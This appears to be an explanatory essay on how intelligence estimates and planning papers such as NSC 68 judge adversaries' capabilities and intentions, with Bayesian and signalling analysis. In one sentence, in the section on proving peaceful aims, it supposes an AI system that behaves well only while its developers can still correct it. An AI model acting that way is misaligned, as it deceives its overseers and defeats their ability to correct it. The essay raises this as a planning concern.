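# How government planning papers handle threats when the adversary's intentions are uncertain, and what carries over to advanced AI

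## What does a planner need to know about an adversary, and how much of it can be known?

Governments write planning papers to work out in advance how to arm, whom to try to deter, what to negotiate over and what to prepare for, usually before they know what the other side intends. *Estimative Intelligence* (Ford 1993) recounts that the American system for judging foreign threats took its present shape in the autumn of 1950, after intelligence officers had failed to warn of two attacks in Korea within six months. Planners now face the same difficulty with advanced AI, where the possible adversary may be a rival state or the AI system itself.

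According to *The Content of Intelligence*, an essay on what a security policy requires, a planner needs to know what instruments other countries can put behind their policies and what direction those policies are likely to take. These are usually called capability and intention. A capability is what an actor could do if it chose to, given its means and the defences it would meet. An intention is what an actor plans or would choose to do, often only under certain conditions. A threat estimate is a judgment, based on both, of what harm an actor could and might do, by when, and how likely that harm is.

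### Why a threat takes both

A threat requires both capability and intention. *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*, an early CIA paper by Abbot Smith, gives an example of capability without intention. Britain could certainly conquer Iceland, which would affect American security, but US estimators did not worry about this because it would serve no British aim that they knew of. Smith also quoted an estimate in which capability was missing: a political party in Japan almost certainly could not seize control of the government, whatever it wanted.

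American judgments about China and Taiwan are a current example. In 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then the senior US commander in the region, gave a warning that fixed the year 2027 in the public debate. *The US is re-evaluating the threat of Chinese military action in Taiwan* (Yang, 2026) reports him as warning that China wanted to be *ready* to invade within six years, while Fox News' *US intel softens on China threat* has him warning that China could *attempt* to take the island in that time. The first claim is about capability and the second is closer to intention, but people have used "2027" to refer to both.

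In March 2026 the US intelligence agencies assessed China's intentions and capabilities separately. They judged that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and had no fixed timeline, but that Chinese forces were making "steady but uneven progress" towards being able to seize it. A few months earlier the Pentagon had said that China was preparing to be able to win such a fight by 2027, according to Reuters' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). The two statements are compatible. The agencies' 2024 and 2025 assessments had described the build-up without judging intent, as Fox News notes, so the judgment on intent was new in 2026. Brent Sadler, a retired Navy captain at the Heritage Foundation, thought readers would make too much of it. "Intentions can change in a New York second," he said; what mattered was where the money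 and materials were going.

### What makes one easier to know than the other

Sadler's complaint is the standard argument for planning against capabilities, and it has considerable merit. Missiles and ships take years to build and are hard to hide completely, so they can eventually be counted. In December 1957 the American agencies expected the Soviet Union to have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961. According to Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, it had four. Satellite photographs corrected the estimate during 1961, but they could not have shown whether Soviet leaders meant to fire the missiles they had.

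Estimates of capability are less reliable when they project into the future, though. Forecasting an adversary's forces several years ahead also means forecasting its decisions. Part of the 1957 error was a guess that Moscow would build missiles at full speed, when Soviet leaders in fact chose to wait for a better missile. Outside help can also upset a projection. *Testimony of Joseph Nye* (1996) told a US commission on intelligence that Iran would need about ten years to make a nuclear weapon with its own resources, and perhaps far less if material and experts leaked out of the collapsing Soviet Union. Capabilities can also decline. *China May Not Be Ready to Invade Taiwan Next Year* (2026), in International Business Times, reported that in October 2026 US officials believed Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign inside the Chinese military had helped to set back an invasion.

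Intentions pose a different problem because an adversary may hide them, as states planning an attack normally do, or abandon them overnight. Before the Second World War, an instructor at the US Army's staff school used to silence advocates of guessing the enemy's intentions by citing von Kluck, a German general who in 1914 changed his mind four times in one day and issued three different orders.

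An adversary's intention may also be conditional. The agencies' 2026 judgment on Taiwan is that Beijing, in deciding whether to use force, will weigh the readiness of its own military, Taiwan's politics and actions, and whether the United States will intervene. The question "does China intend to invade?" then has no yes-or-no answer. An estimator can only say under which conditions China would decide to invade, and two of the three factors depend partly on choices in Washington and Taipei.

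The difference matters most when an estimator wants to rule something out. Smith observed that estimators can generally establish that a country is physically unable to do something, but rarely that it is politically, morally or psychologically unable. Few people would have said beforehand that Tito, the Yugoslav leader, could bring himself to break with Stalin, or that the United States could give up isolationism. Smith advised estimators to reject many courses of action as improbable, but never to reject one as impossible.

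Planners can still learn something about an adversary's intentions. In *Notes on Some Aspects of Intelligence Estimates*, Harold Kehm replied to Smith and to a Colonel Kirtland who wanted more attention to intentions. Kehm argued that a government is easier to read than a single commander because outsiders can observe the past conduct, domestic pressure and economic circumstances that shape what it does. He thought the British had understood German intentions well in both world wars, but that the Germans had misjudged American and Russian intentions in both. He conceded that nobody could measure intentions as precisely as capabilities, and that an enemy might plant false signs of its intentions.

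### Secrets and mysteries

Intelligence writers distinguish between secrets, which the adversary knows and conceals from the planner, and mysteries, which nobody knows yet. Nye gave the commission an example of each. The size of the warhead on the SS-20, a Soviet missile, was a secret that a spy could steal. Whether Boris Yeltsin would still be president of Russia in a year was a mystery, and stealing his papers would not have helped, because Yeltsin did not know either.

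It is often impossible to know whether a government will go to war until very late, because it hasn't decided yet. Argentina's junta probably gave the order to invade the Falkland Islands on 31 March or 1 April 1982, and its troops landed on 2 April. A spy who copied every document in Buenos Aires in mid-March would have found no such order.

The commission's chapter, *The Need to Maintain an Intelligence Capability*, draws the same distinction but blurs it a little, because its examples of mysteries include what a foreign leader is thinking, which the leader knows. A decision that exists only in the leader's head is a secret, even if nobody can steal it. It differs from a decision the leader has not made, because the leader might confide it to someone or give the order to carry it out.

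An estimator often cannot tell whether an adversary's decision is hidden or has not yet been made. On 15 November 1950, the US intelligence agencies wrote in an early National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) that the point at which Soviet leaders would decide on general war was "not now determinable". An NIE gives the agencies' agreed judgment on a question, including any dissents. Less than four weeks later, they wrote in another NIE that they could not disregard the possibility that Moscow had already decided. Better spying might have revealed the decision if Moscow had made one, but would have found nothing if it had not.

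A government can use the distinction between secrets and mysteries to decide where to put its effort. Collecting more intelligence can uncover secrets. For mysteries, Nye wanted wide reading in open sources and several separate teams of analysts, because no stolen document would settle the teams' disagreements.

### Who judges, who plans, who decides

In principle, the estimator judges the adversary, the planner chooses the response, and the policymaker sets the objective the response must serve. Military staffs had worked this way for decades. The intelligence officer listed what the enemy could do, and the commander, who was both planner and decision-maker, tested each course of action open to his own side against each item on the list.

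The division explains how two parts of one government can act on different assessments of a threat without either being wrong. International Business Times' *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the US Army was preparing for a possible Chinese attack on Taiwan by 2027, although intelligence assessments gave no timetable for one. The agencies had assessed Beijing's plans, while the Army had to consider what it would need if those plans changed. Nye, who had both produced and used intelligence estimates, described a general who tells his analysts to bring him their worst-case estimate instead of their best one, because he may have to take forces to the place they are assessing.

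Policymakers also do not have to accept the estimates they are given. Garthoff points out that NSC 68, the American strategy paper of April 1950, took its figure for future Soviet atomic bombs from the CIA but ignored the agency's view that the bombs would not necessarily lead to an attack.

Nye never asked analysts what the policy should be, but he did ask whether the policy he favoured would lead to disaster. To answer that, an analyst has to consider his own government's plans as well as the enemy's. In the early years of the CIA, estimators were told not to do this, or not to "G-2 our own policy" (G-2 is the Army's name for a staff intelligence section).

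Smith thought the ban did damage. He separated gross capability, what an actor could do if nobody opposed it, from net capability, what it could achieve against the opposition it would probably meet. China's ability to send and supply about 150,000 troops in Indochina was a gross capability, while its ability to take the island of Quemoy if only Chinese Nationalist forces defended it was a net one. Policymakers need net estimates, but a net estimate of a Soviet attack on Western Europe depends on Western war plans, which the estimators did not have. As a result, Smith complained, no national estimate gave the probable outcome of such an attack. Policymakers still got an answer, sometimes by making their own estimates "off the cuff".

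Kehm rejected the terms because the Soviets could do almost anything without opposition, so a gross capability had no practical meaning. Every capability applies only to a stated set of circumstances and changes when they change. He also objected to intelligence officers playing both sides of a war game alone, since keeping up with the enemy was a full-time job. He wanted them to play it jointly with the planners.

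Much of this disagreement is about terminology, and there Kehm seems to have the stronger case, but Smith's practical point still holds. One estimate credited Soviet forces with "the capability of overrunning continental Europe", which is of little use to a reader who doesn't know whether it assumes any resistance. The definition of capability given earlier uses the net sense, meaning what a force could do against opposition. Estimating that requires some knowledge of one's own side's defences, so estimating can never be entirely separated from planning.

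Another dispute concerned how much an estimator may leave out. The strictest military teachers wanted every significant enemy capability listed, and some wanted the commander to prepare for all of them as if each were certain. Smith doubted that any competent commander had ever worked like that. For national estimates, he proposed that analysts cut the list to two to six courses of action, explain why some looked more likely than others, and let policymakers choose which to plan on. Kehm wanted a separate paragraph on intentions that either set out the critical evidence or plainly admitted that there were no reliable indications.

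Korea illustrates Kehm's paragraph. On 19 June 1950 the CIA issued a memorandum on North Korea's capabilities. Ford writes that a few junior analysts in Washington had wanted it to include a serious warning of invasion, but its drafters addressed only capabilities, not intentions. North Korea invaded six days later. The drafters had also underestimated its capabilities, judging it strong enough to achieve only limited objectives, though these included capturing Seoul.

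### The kinds of paper

Five kinds of document carry most of this work.

- In an intelligence estimate, analysts judge what foreign actors can do and may do; besides the NIEs, American examples include the yearly report on worldwide threats by the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026), which looks mainly at the next twelve months.
- In a national strategy, a government states its objectives and the broad means by which it will pursue them.
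- In a defence review, a defence ministry works out which forces it needs over the coming years and what it can afford.
- In a contingency plan, officials lay down who will do what if a particular event happens.
- In a risk register, officials list many different dangers side by side and usually score each for likelihood and impact.

### Two ways to be wrong

A planner can misjudge an adversary's intentions by treating a limited adversary, one whose aims stop short of the attack the planner fears, as hostile, or by treating a hostile adversary as limited.

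China's entry into the Korean War shows how a hostile actor can be mistaken for one with limited aims. On 12 October 1950 the CIA told President Truman that full-scale Chinese intervention was not probable that year unless the Soviet Union decided on global war. By 8 November the agencies had found Chinese troops in North Korea. They estimated that there were 30,000 to 40,000 and thought their purpose was to keep a Communist foothold there. On 24 November the agencies judged that the Chinese would continue holding operations and that the evidence for a full offensive was inconclusive. The same day, General MacArthur, the commander in the field, told American units that the war would be over in two weeks. On 25 November some 30 Chinese divisions attacked and drove his forces back down the peninsula. The agencies had misjudged both the number of troops and their purpose. Believing that the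 purpose was modest probably made the small number easier to accept, though Ford does not claim this.

Overestimating a threat can also do harm. Garthoff writes that American estimators of the early Cold War leaned towards the worst plausible case because they believed that an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only mean too much insurance. He plainly doubts that overestimates are so harmless. Needless forces cost money, and an adversary that watches them grow may build more of its own or adopt aims it did not have before. A planner who assumes hostility can also miss a settlement that was on offer.

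Overestimates of a threat are also harder to detect than underestimates. Events corrected MacArthur's optimism after one day. But when a government arms against an attack nobody was planning, no attack comes, and officials can always credit the arms. Between 1946 and 1952, American worst-case estimates usually put a Soviet attack one and a half to two years away, and the date kept moving later as the years passed.

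## How does a planning paper get from a threat estimate to a recommendation?

On 31 January 1950 President Truman decided to continue work on the hydrogen bomb, and told his Secretaries of State and Defense to re-examine American objectives in peace and war. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb the previous August, up to three years earlier than most American estimates, and Communists had taken control of mainland China. Truman received the answer, a paper of about seventy pages called *NSC 68* (1950), on 7 April. Paul Nitze, head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, led the drafting. *NSC 68* recommends a rapid build-up of political, economic and military strength. It sets out all the reasoning, from the purpose of the United States to a list of programmes, so a reader can check each step.

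### The strategy Truman already had

The new paper built on NSC 20/4, a strategy that Truman had approved in November 1948 and that Drew (1994), in *NSC-68*, reprints in full. James Forrestal, then Secretary of Defense, had asked for the strategy because he doubted that he could defend the country within a $15 billion budget. George Kennan, Nitze's predecessor and the diplomat behind containment, oversaw the drafting. Containment was the policy of blocking Soviet expansion until the Soviet system changed. In his "Long Telegram" from Moscow in February 1946, Kennan had warned that each success encouraged Stalin to expand further. In an article signed "X" in July 1947, he had argued that steadily frustrating Soviet ambitions would eventually break up Soviet power or mellow it.

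Kennan's staff wrote in NSC 20/4 that Soviet leaders ultimately wanted to dominate the world but were probably not planning any deliberate armed action that would involve the United States. They thought Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe, and the Near East as far as Cairo, in about six months. They also expected that the Soviet Union would probably be capable of serious air attacks on the United States, including atomic ones, by 1955 at the latest. In a footnote, they warned that these capabilities were not an estimate of intentions and did not account for any counter-action, so they are gross capabilities in Smith's sense.

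From this they concluded that the United States needed a level of readiness it could maintain for as long as necessary, and they set no deadline. Forrestal asked for $16.9 billion the following week but did not persuade Truman. Eighteen months later Nitze's team described a similar adversary and gave a similar date for the danger, but recommended a far larger and more urgent effort.

### How the argument runs

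Truman asked the team what the Soviet Union's "probable fission bomb capability and possible thermonuclear bomb capability" meant for American objectives and plans. He didn't ask it to establish whether Soviet aims were hostile.

They answered that question anyway, near the start of the paper. After a short account of how two world wars had left only two great powers, they took the American purpose from the preamble to the Constitution, which was to preserve a free society. They contrasted this purpose with the "fundamental design" of the Kremlin. They wrote that Soviet leaders wanted to keep absolute power at home and in the countries they controlled, and believed that this required them to extend their authority and eventually eliminate all effective opposition. The part on the design is two paragraphs long and cites no evidence. In the next part, they reasoned that a dictatorship cannot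 tolerate free societies because their existence threatens its hold on its own subjects. On this view, Soviet hostility followed from the nature of the regime, and the United States could not soften it without submitting.

Much of the recommendation follows from this. If Moscow regards every free society as an affront, the contest is worldwide, and the drafters wrote that a defeat of free institutions anywhere was a defeat everywhere. If the regime's nature causes the hostility, the crisis will last until the regime changes, so they made a fundamental change in the Soviet system, preferably from within, an American objective. They also called force a last resort for a free society, which largely ruled out preventive war long before they discussed it as an option.

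NSC 68 treated Soviet capabilities much more carefully than Soviet aims. It put Soviet national product at $65 billion in 1949 and American at $250 billion, and compared steel, aluminium, electricity and oil. It said it was not known whether Soviet forces had the reserves for a long war. A reader can see which figures to dispute, but the account of Soviet aims gave no ranges or alternatives.

The figures could still be wrong. In a 1993 lecture that Drew includes, Nitze recalled that the CIA had estimated that the Soviet army had about 175 combat-capable divisions. The agencies later found that only a third were at full strength and another third were little more than skeleton units.

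The assessment of American capabilities showed that a build-up was affordable and urgent. The United States was spending 6 to 7 percent of its national product on defence, against 13.8 percent in the Soviet Union, and in an emergency could devote more than half of it to military purposes and foreign aid. But adding much military power in peacetime would take two to three years, so a build-up that began in 1950 would take effect in 1952 or 1953.

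In the section on present risks, the drafters argued that with weak conventional forces, Washington would have to either give way or start a global war whenever Moscow made a local move. They therefore expected Moscow to try piecemeal aggression. In the section on atomic weapons, they rejected a promise not to use the bomb first, because allies with few other defences would think the United States had abandoned them.

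### Who has to prove what

The paper describes Soviet strategy as a new form of "traditional Russian caution", which sought the largest results for the smallest risks. It then links this account of intentions to its account of capabilities in one sentence, adding that there was "no justification in Soviet theory or practice for predicting" that Moscow would hold back if it became convinced that one conclusive blow could bring the United States down.

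The drafters were not predicting an attack. Read narrowly, the sentence follows Smith's rule that an estimator should never reject a course of action as impossible. But in the argument, it shifts the burden of proof onto anyone who believed that Moscow would hold back. Anyone who feared an attack did not have to prove anything, even though Soviet theory and practice gave no firm grounds for predicting one either. The caution that the drafters had just described was at least some evidence of restraint. A planner could also write the same sentence about almost any hostile government, so it does not help distinguish governments that would attack from those that would not.

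It can still be reasonable to demand more proof of good intentions than of bad ones if wrongly trusting an adversary could destroy the country and wrongly distrusting it would only waste money. But this holds only if the precautions are themselves fairly safe. The drafters admitted that a build-up might lead the Kremlin to start a general war, or to go too far in testing American resolve. They called these "lesser risks" than those of weakness, but did not estimate either set of risks.

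NSC 68 also placed the burden of proof on Moscow in arms control. It said that Washington must assume Soviet bad faith until it saw concrete evidence of a decisive change in policy, and doubted that such a change could come without a change in the Soviet system. This is a planning assumption, a statement that planners treat as true so that they can make a plan. Very little could count as evidence against it. Under the paper's reasoning, a refusal of fair terms would expose Moscow's design. If Moscow unexpectedly accepted effective controls on both atomic and conventional weapons but changed nothing else, the United States would still have to think very carefully about whether to sign.

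The sentence about the conclusive blow also simplified the planner's problem. If Soviet leaders are holding back only because they can't deliver the blow, the planner needs to know when they will be able to, but not what they intend.

### How 1954 became the critical date

To reach their date, the drafters took an estimate of how many bombs the Soviet Union could make, assumed that 40 to 60 percent would hit their targets, and judged that 100 bombs on target would seriously damage the United States. The last column of the table below applies the lower percentage to the lower estimate and the higher percentage to the higher one.

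| Date | Estimated Soviet bombs | Bombs on target |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1950 | 10–20 | 4–12 |
| Mid-1951 | 25–45 | 10–27 |
| Mid-1952 | 45–90 | 18–54 |
| Mid-1953 | 70–135 | 28–81 |
| Mid-1954 | 200 | 80–120 |

The 1954 stockpile estimate matters most, and it is the only one without a range. For 1953, the high figure is nearly double the low one. The hit rate was even less certain. The drafters said they had no evaluated estimate of Soviet accuracy, and offered 40 to 60 percent as what a planner might assume. Moscow would need 250 bombs to put 100 on target at 40 percent, and about 167 at 60 percent. The drafters didn't explain why 100 was the threshold. They noted that the stockpile figures covered only known or deducible plants, so the true number could be higher, or lower if those plants ran into trouble.

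The date also doesn't match the condition in the earlier sentence, in which Moscow might strike if it believed that one blow could cause America's *downfall*. The 1954 calculation is about *serious damage*, and it assumes a surprise attack and no better defences than the United States had already planned. The drafters expected a decisive first strike to become possible only "in time", after the Soviet arsenal had grown further, so the critical date comes before the capability that they thought might tempt Moscow to attack.

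*NSC 68* took its stockpile figures from the CIA's *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb* (ORE 91-49). As Garthoff noted, it ignored the same estimate's judgment that even 200 bombs would not necessarily lead to a Soviet attack. Timing may explain a small part of the omission, since the estimate is dated 6 April 1950, one day before Truman received *NSC 68*. But a draft had been circulating since February, and *NSC 68* did include the estimate's figures.

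The intelligence offices of the armed services and the State Department all dissented from the CIA's judgment, and on 9 June the CIA accepted a revised estimate, under pressure according to Garthoff. Truman read only that the agencies agreed about the number of bombs, but a fair summary would also have told him that they disagreed about what Moscow would do with them.

Garthoff notes that the Soviet Union had no stockpile of ready weapons in 1950, although the estimate put it at 10 to 20 bombs and a CIA memorandum that August put it at 25. This doesn't prove that the 1954 figure was badly wrong, because production could have caught up by then, and Garthoff calls the estimate only "somewhat inflated". In November 1950 the agencies raised their figure for mid-1954 to 245.

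Nitze later complained that people had misread the date. In the 1993 lecture, he said that 1954 was the year when, if the United States did nothing, the Soviet Union would have enough bombs to deter an American atomic attack on its territory. He said his team had not expected war that year and did not think Soviet leaders had a fixed plan to attack. This is a better argument than the one about a conclusive blow. Western Europe depended on the American nuclear threat because its armies were weak, and the threat would be less believable once Moscow could answer in kind, even if Moscow had no plan to attack. Stronger conventional forces would make sense whether Soviet leaders were reckless or cautious. The 1950 text contains some of this reasoning, but its conclusions put a surprise atomic attack first.

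### Were the alternatives fair?

NSC 68 considered four courses of action: continuing current policies, isolation, war and a rapid build-up. It recommended the build-up, but the other three all had supporters. Truman had begun 1950 committed to current policies, and Louis Johnson, his Secretary of Defense, had promised him a military budget of about $13 billion. Senator Robert Taft's wing of the Republican party opposed any extended engagement abroad. Some Americans wanted a preventive war, and NSC 68 conceded the force of their argument that free countries might mobilise fully only in wartime.

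Even so, the comparison strongly favored one option. The drafters argued that continuing current policies would lead to a gradual retreat and then to isolation. Isolation would let Moscow dominate Eurasia, after which the United States would have to surrender or fight alone. They also argued that an atomic attack would not make the Soviet Union capitulate, and that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant. This left what they called "the remaining course of action". They refused to treat negotiation as a separate course, because any acceptable settlement could only record what Western strength had already achieved. Several of these steps rely on the paper's earlier account of Soviet aims. For example, the drafters dismissed a neutral Germany or Japan as unreal "given the Kremlin design for world domination".

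NSC-68 left out several options, the most important of which was a smaller build-up. According to Nitze's lecture, the senior officers his team consulted at first wanted only a few more air groups, a couple of divisions and some ships, and could not imagine an increase of more than $5 billion. Nitze privately expected to need about $40 billion a year for four or five years. Truman could not compare the two because the paper contains no cost figures. Nitze explained in 1993 that Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, had wanted the government to settle its policy before it discussed implementation. In 1953 he had said more bluntly that with a figure in the paper "we never would have gotten the concurrences", according to the chapter *NSC-68* in *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze.

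Acheson said openly that he had wanted a document to "bludgeon the mass mind" of the top of government. Nitze objected to this description and said he had been writing a detailed assessment for the President. But records from March 1950 show him looking for "a gospel which lends itself to preaching". The text is probably best read as both strategy and advocacy, which would help explain why it dismisses the alternatives so neatly.

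On 12 April Truman sent the paper to the National Security Council and asked for a clearer account of the programmes and their probable cost. He did not approve its conclusions until 30 September, three months after North Korea had invaded the South. That December he endorsed a four-year programme, and the defence budget for that fiscal year came to $48.2 billion.

The invasion supported part of the team's assessment of Soviet leaders. In February, Nitze had written that they were becoming more willing to risk using force in local areas, and had listed Korea among the places where they might test American resolve. But the invasion provided no evidence that they would launch a surprise atomic attack.

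The steps from objectives to programmes were weak as well. The paper lists eleven kinds of measure, including higher taxes, military aid, civil defence and covert operations, but gives no quantities. In August 1950 the Joint Chiefs of Staff complained that they still had no clear objectives for a global war. Nitze's staff began a paper on the subject, but Acheson stopped it because he feared a leak. Near the end of Truman's term Nitze wrote that American programmes had never been consistent with the stated objectives. Defense officials had told him repeatedly that nobody had designed the defence programme to achieve those objectives.

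### What Kennan and Bohlen objected to

Kennan and Charles Bohlen, another of the State Department's Soviet specialists, told Nitze that early drafts exaggerated Moscow's desire to expand. Nitze recalled Bohlen saying that Soviet leaders cared most about keeping power at home, next about controlling their satellites, and last about spreading their system to the rest of the world. Nitze changed the wording to bring it closer to this view, but said he never satisfied either man.

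The final text seems to show why. It puts power at home first and the satellites second, but it also makes expansion a condition for keeping both, so Bohlen's ranking makes little practical difference. If Soviet leaders put their own survival first and regarded expansion as optional, they would hardly risk everything on an atomic attack while the United States could retaliate, but they might if they believed they had to expand to survive.

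Kennan judged Soviet intentions largely from the country's circumstances. In *Foreign Service Dispatch 116* (1952), which he sent as ambassador in Moscow, he argued that in 1945 Soviet leaders did not want another major war for a very long time. The last one had exhausted the country and set back its industrial plans by about a decade, and they still had to consolidate their hold on Eastern Europe. Kehm thought this kind of evidence made governments' intentions readable. It counts against a deliberate war, but much less against pressure, subversion or a local attack by an ally.

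Nitze defended his reading by arguing that Soviet leaders took their ideology seriously. They believed that communism would eventually triumph everywhere and that they had a duty to help it, so he saw the contest as absolute in a way that a dispute over territory or resources would not be. He acknowledged that others disagreed, and left historians to sort out the evidence. He also denied that his team had broken with Kennan's policy, and NSC 68 partly supports him, because its conclusions repeat NSC 20/4's judgment that Soviet leaders "probably do not intend deliberate armed action" against the United States. NSC 68 therefore combines a moderate estimate of Soviet intentions with a programme that its drafters justified largely by the danger of a surprise attack.

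Bohlen later suggested a way to justify rearmament without relying on an estimate of Soviet intentions. In *The Bases of Soviet Action*, a memorandum for a review of the strategy, he called such estimates highly speculative. He based Western rearmament instead on features of the Soviet system that nobody seriously disputed, among them that it was a heavily armed totalitarian state that kept adding to its military strength. A planner could accept this without deciding between Nitze and Kennan. But it doesn't settle how large the forces should be, which was the subject of much of the argument in 1950.

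### Project Solarium

President Eisenhower took office in January 1953 committed to lower taxes and a balanced budget. That summer, in an exercise called Project Solarium, he had three teams each develop one strategy and make the best case they could for it. Kennan led the team that argued for continuing containment at a cost the country could bear for many years. The second team proposed to draw a line around the Soviet bloc and warn Moscow that crossing it would mean general war. The third wanted to push Soviet power back and accepted a greater risk of war to do so. The teams presented their cases to Eisenhower and his advisers in July.

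In 1950 the people who wanted the build-up also wrote the descriptions of the alternatives. In 1953 each strategy had a team assigned to make it work, and rival teams that could point out its drawbacks. But all three teams started from the premise that the Soviet Union was hostile, and none was assigned to argue for an early settlement, so the exercise tested the proposed measures much more thoroughly than the estimate of Soviet intentions.

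Eisenhower approved the resulting strategy, NSC 162/2, in October 1953. It combined the first team's long-term containment, which relied on allies, with something close to the second team's threat of nuclear retaliation, and it dropped most of the third team's programme. NSC 162/2 judged that Moscow was unlikely to start a general war deliberately in the next few years, and it planned for a long contest with no critical date. It also defined the problem as meeting the Soviet threat without seriously weakening the American economy, so cost was part of the question from the start. The savings came largely from relying more on nuclear weapons, a dependence that Nitze's team had wanted to reduce.

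## Can intentions be inferred from what an adversary says, does and builds?

Nitze and Kennan disagreed about Soviet aims partly because Nitze relied on what Soviet leaders professed and Kennan on their country's circumstances. To judge a government's intentions, outsiders can study what its leaders say, how it behaves and what weapons it builds. Any of these can mislead, since leaders lie, and a government may retreat only because it has run out of money or buy tanks because it is afraid. A clue is useful only to the extent that hostile governments are more or less likely to produce it than governments with limited aims.

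### Cheap talk and costly signals

Political scientists call a statement cheap talk if making it does the speaker no harm, whether or not it is true. A government planning a war can say it wants peace as easily as any other government can. A costly signal is an act that would harm a hostile government more than a peaceful one, such as giving up the forces needed for an attack. Similarly, a state that wants to prove it will fight has to do something that would harm a bluffer. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that such signals can work even if an honest sender loses nothing by sending them, as long as a dishonest one would.

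*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to create such costs. Leaders sink costs when they spend money up front that they can't recover whatever happens next, for example by mobilising troops. They tie their hands when they arrange to suffer later if they back down, typically by making a public commitment that voters would punish them for breaking. *Introduction* (Reiter, 2025) traces the idea of tying hands to Thomas Schelling, an economist who in the 1950s was looking for ways to make others believe American threats to fight for distant interests.

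In Fearon's mathematical model, leaders never bluff by sending either kind of signal and then giving way when challenged. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but tying their hands also makes war more likely. Fearon acknowledged that leaders do seem to bluff in some real crises, and he treated this as a puzzle. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2021) reports later experiments that added costs the sender pays in instalments and costs the sender can later reduce. All four kinds of cost made signals more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs also did so when they were low.

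### How far a clue should move an estimate

Bayes' rule shows how much an action should change the estimated probability that an adversary is hostile. In an invented example, an estimator starts with a probability of 0.30 that the adversary is hostile and 0.70 that its aims are limited. If a share *h* of hostile adversaries and a share *l* of those with limited aims would take some action, the probability of hostility after seeing it is 0.30*h* / (0.30*h* + 0.70*l*). The table applies this formula to three actions, starting from 0.30 each time.

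| Action | Hostile adversaries that would take it | Limited adversaries that would take it | Probability of hostility afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace declaration | 90% | 95% | 0.29 |
| Unilateral force cut | 10% | 50% | 0.08 |
| Arms build-up | 90% | 60% | 0.39 |

The declaration barely changes the estimate because almost everyone makes one. The force cut changes it a great deal because few hostile adversaries would make one. An arms build-up is expensive and easy to see, but it raises the probability of hostility only to 0.39 because frightened states arm too. This is the root of the security dilemma. Analysts who treat a build-up as proof of hostility assume that a peaceful state in the same position would not have armed.

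An estimator can also learn from what an adversary does not do. With the same numbers, the estimate would rise to 0.46 if the adversary refused to declare peaceful intentions, and fall to 0.10 if it did not arm. In general, an action should change the estimate very little if everyone expected it, but may change it a lot if it was surprising.

NSC 68 got this backwards on arms control. It predicted that Moscow would refuse fair terms, so a refusal should have counted as almost no new evidence about Soviet intentions. An acceptance should have counted for a good deal, unless the paper assumed that a hostile Moscow was just as likely to accept as a peaceful one.

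Estimating the percentages is much harder than doing the arithmetic. Nobody has a large enough sample of hostile governments to count how many cut their forces, so in a real assessment the percentages would be judgments, and two competent analysts could easily disagree about them.

### Why peaceful aims are harder to prove than resolve

Yoder argues that states find it systematically harder to show that they are peaceful than to show that they will fight. One reason is that a rising state has a strong motive to cooperate while it is weak, because stronger states may act to stop its rise if it reveals hostile aims. If this motive led 40 percent of hostile adversaries in the example to cut their forces, instead of 10 percent, a cut would lower the probability of hostility only to 0.26. The same problem could arise with an AI system that behaved well only while its developers could still correct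 it.

Yoder's example is China, which in the early 2000s had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the international order. Some American observers noted that even a hostile China would have cooperated at that stage, because cooperation kept its economy growing and avoided containment. A rising state's threats reveal more about its intentions than its cooperation does, because a state that is willing to fight now will probably be more willing when it is stronger.

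Another reason is that peaceful gestures are often risky for peaceful states too. A government that cuts its army is more exposed to third countries, and signing an arms agreement is weak evidence of peaceful intent unless the terms favour the other side. If only 15 percent of adversaries with limited aims dared to cut their forces, a cut would lower the probability from 0.30 to 0.22, and the estimator would learn almost nothing from the absence of a cut. Voters are also generally quicker to punish a leader for conceding than for standing firm, so a public threat binds a leader more than a public promise of restraint.

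Observers may also misread which issue lies behind an action. A state with compatible aims may decline to help pay for international institutions because a richer country is already paying. The protectionist United States did this in the late nineteenth century while Britain upheld free trade, and Britain could not easily tell it apart from hostility to the free-trade system.

Yoder does not rule out reassurance. In most formal models, the most ambitious states do not disguise their aims, because what they want is valuable enough to pursue immediately. A planner can therefore learn from a rising state's restraint, but mainly that it is not one of these states.

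### What leaders and intelligence agencies relied on

Real observers may not weigh evidence as these models assume. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), Keren Yarhi-Milo examined which clues leaders and intelligence agencies used to judge an adversary's long-term political intentions. She studied American views of the Soviet Union from 1977 to 1980, under Jimmy Carter, and from 1985 to 1988, under Ronald Reagan, as well as British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviewed former officials.

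Yarhi-Milo tested three explanations of how observers infer an adversary's intentions. Under the capabilities thesis, they look at changes in the adversary's military strength. Under the behaviour thesis, they look at acts other than arming that involve risk or sacrifice, such as invading a weaker country or signing a binding treaty. Under her own explanation, the selective attention thesis, leaders notice clues that fit their existing beliefs or are vivid, especially their impressions of people they have met, while intelligence agencies rely on what they are best at measuring, usually weapons and troops.

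In February 1978 Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, sent the President a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant. It did not mention Soviet military strength, although Soviet forces were growing. Brzezinski came to see Soviet interventions in Africa as part of a grand design, while Cyrus Vance, the Secretary of State, thought Moscow was taking opportunities as they arose. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter decided that Soviet aims were expansionist, but Vance still did not. Carter had met the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev in Vienna six months earlier and believed they had reached an understanding. Yarhi-Milo thinks Carter's sense of betrayal helps explain why he reacted so strongly. The intelligence agencies also disagreed with one another, but they all based their judgments on Soviet military strength, and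 those that rated Soviet forces more highly expected Moscow to behave more aggressively.

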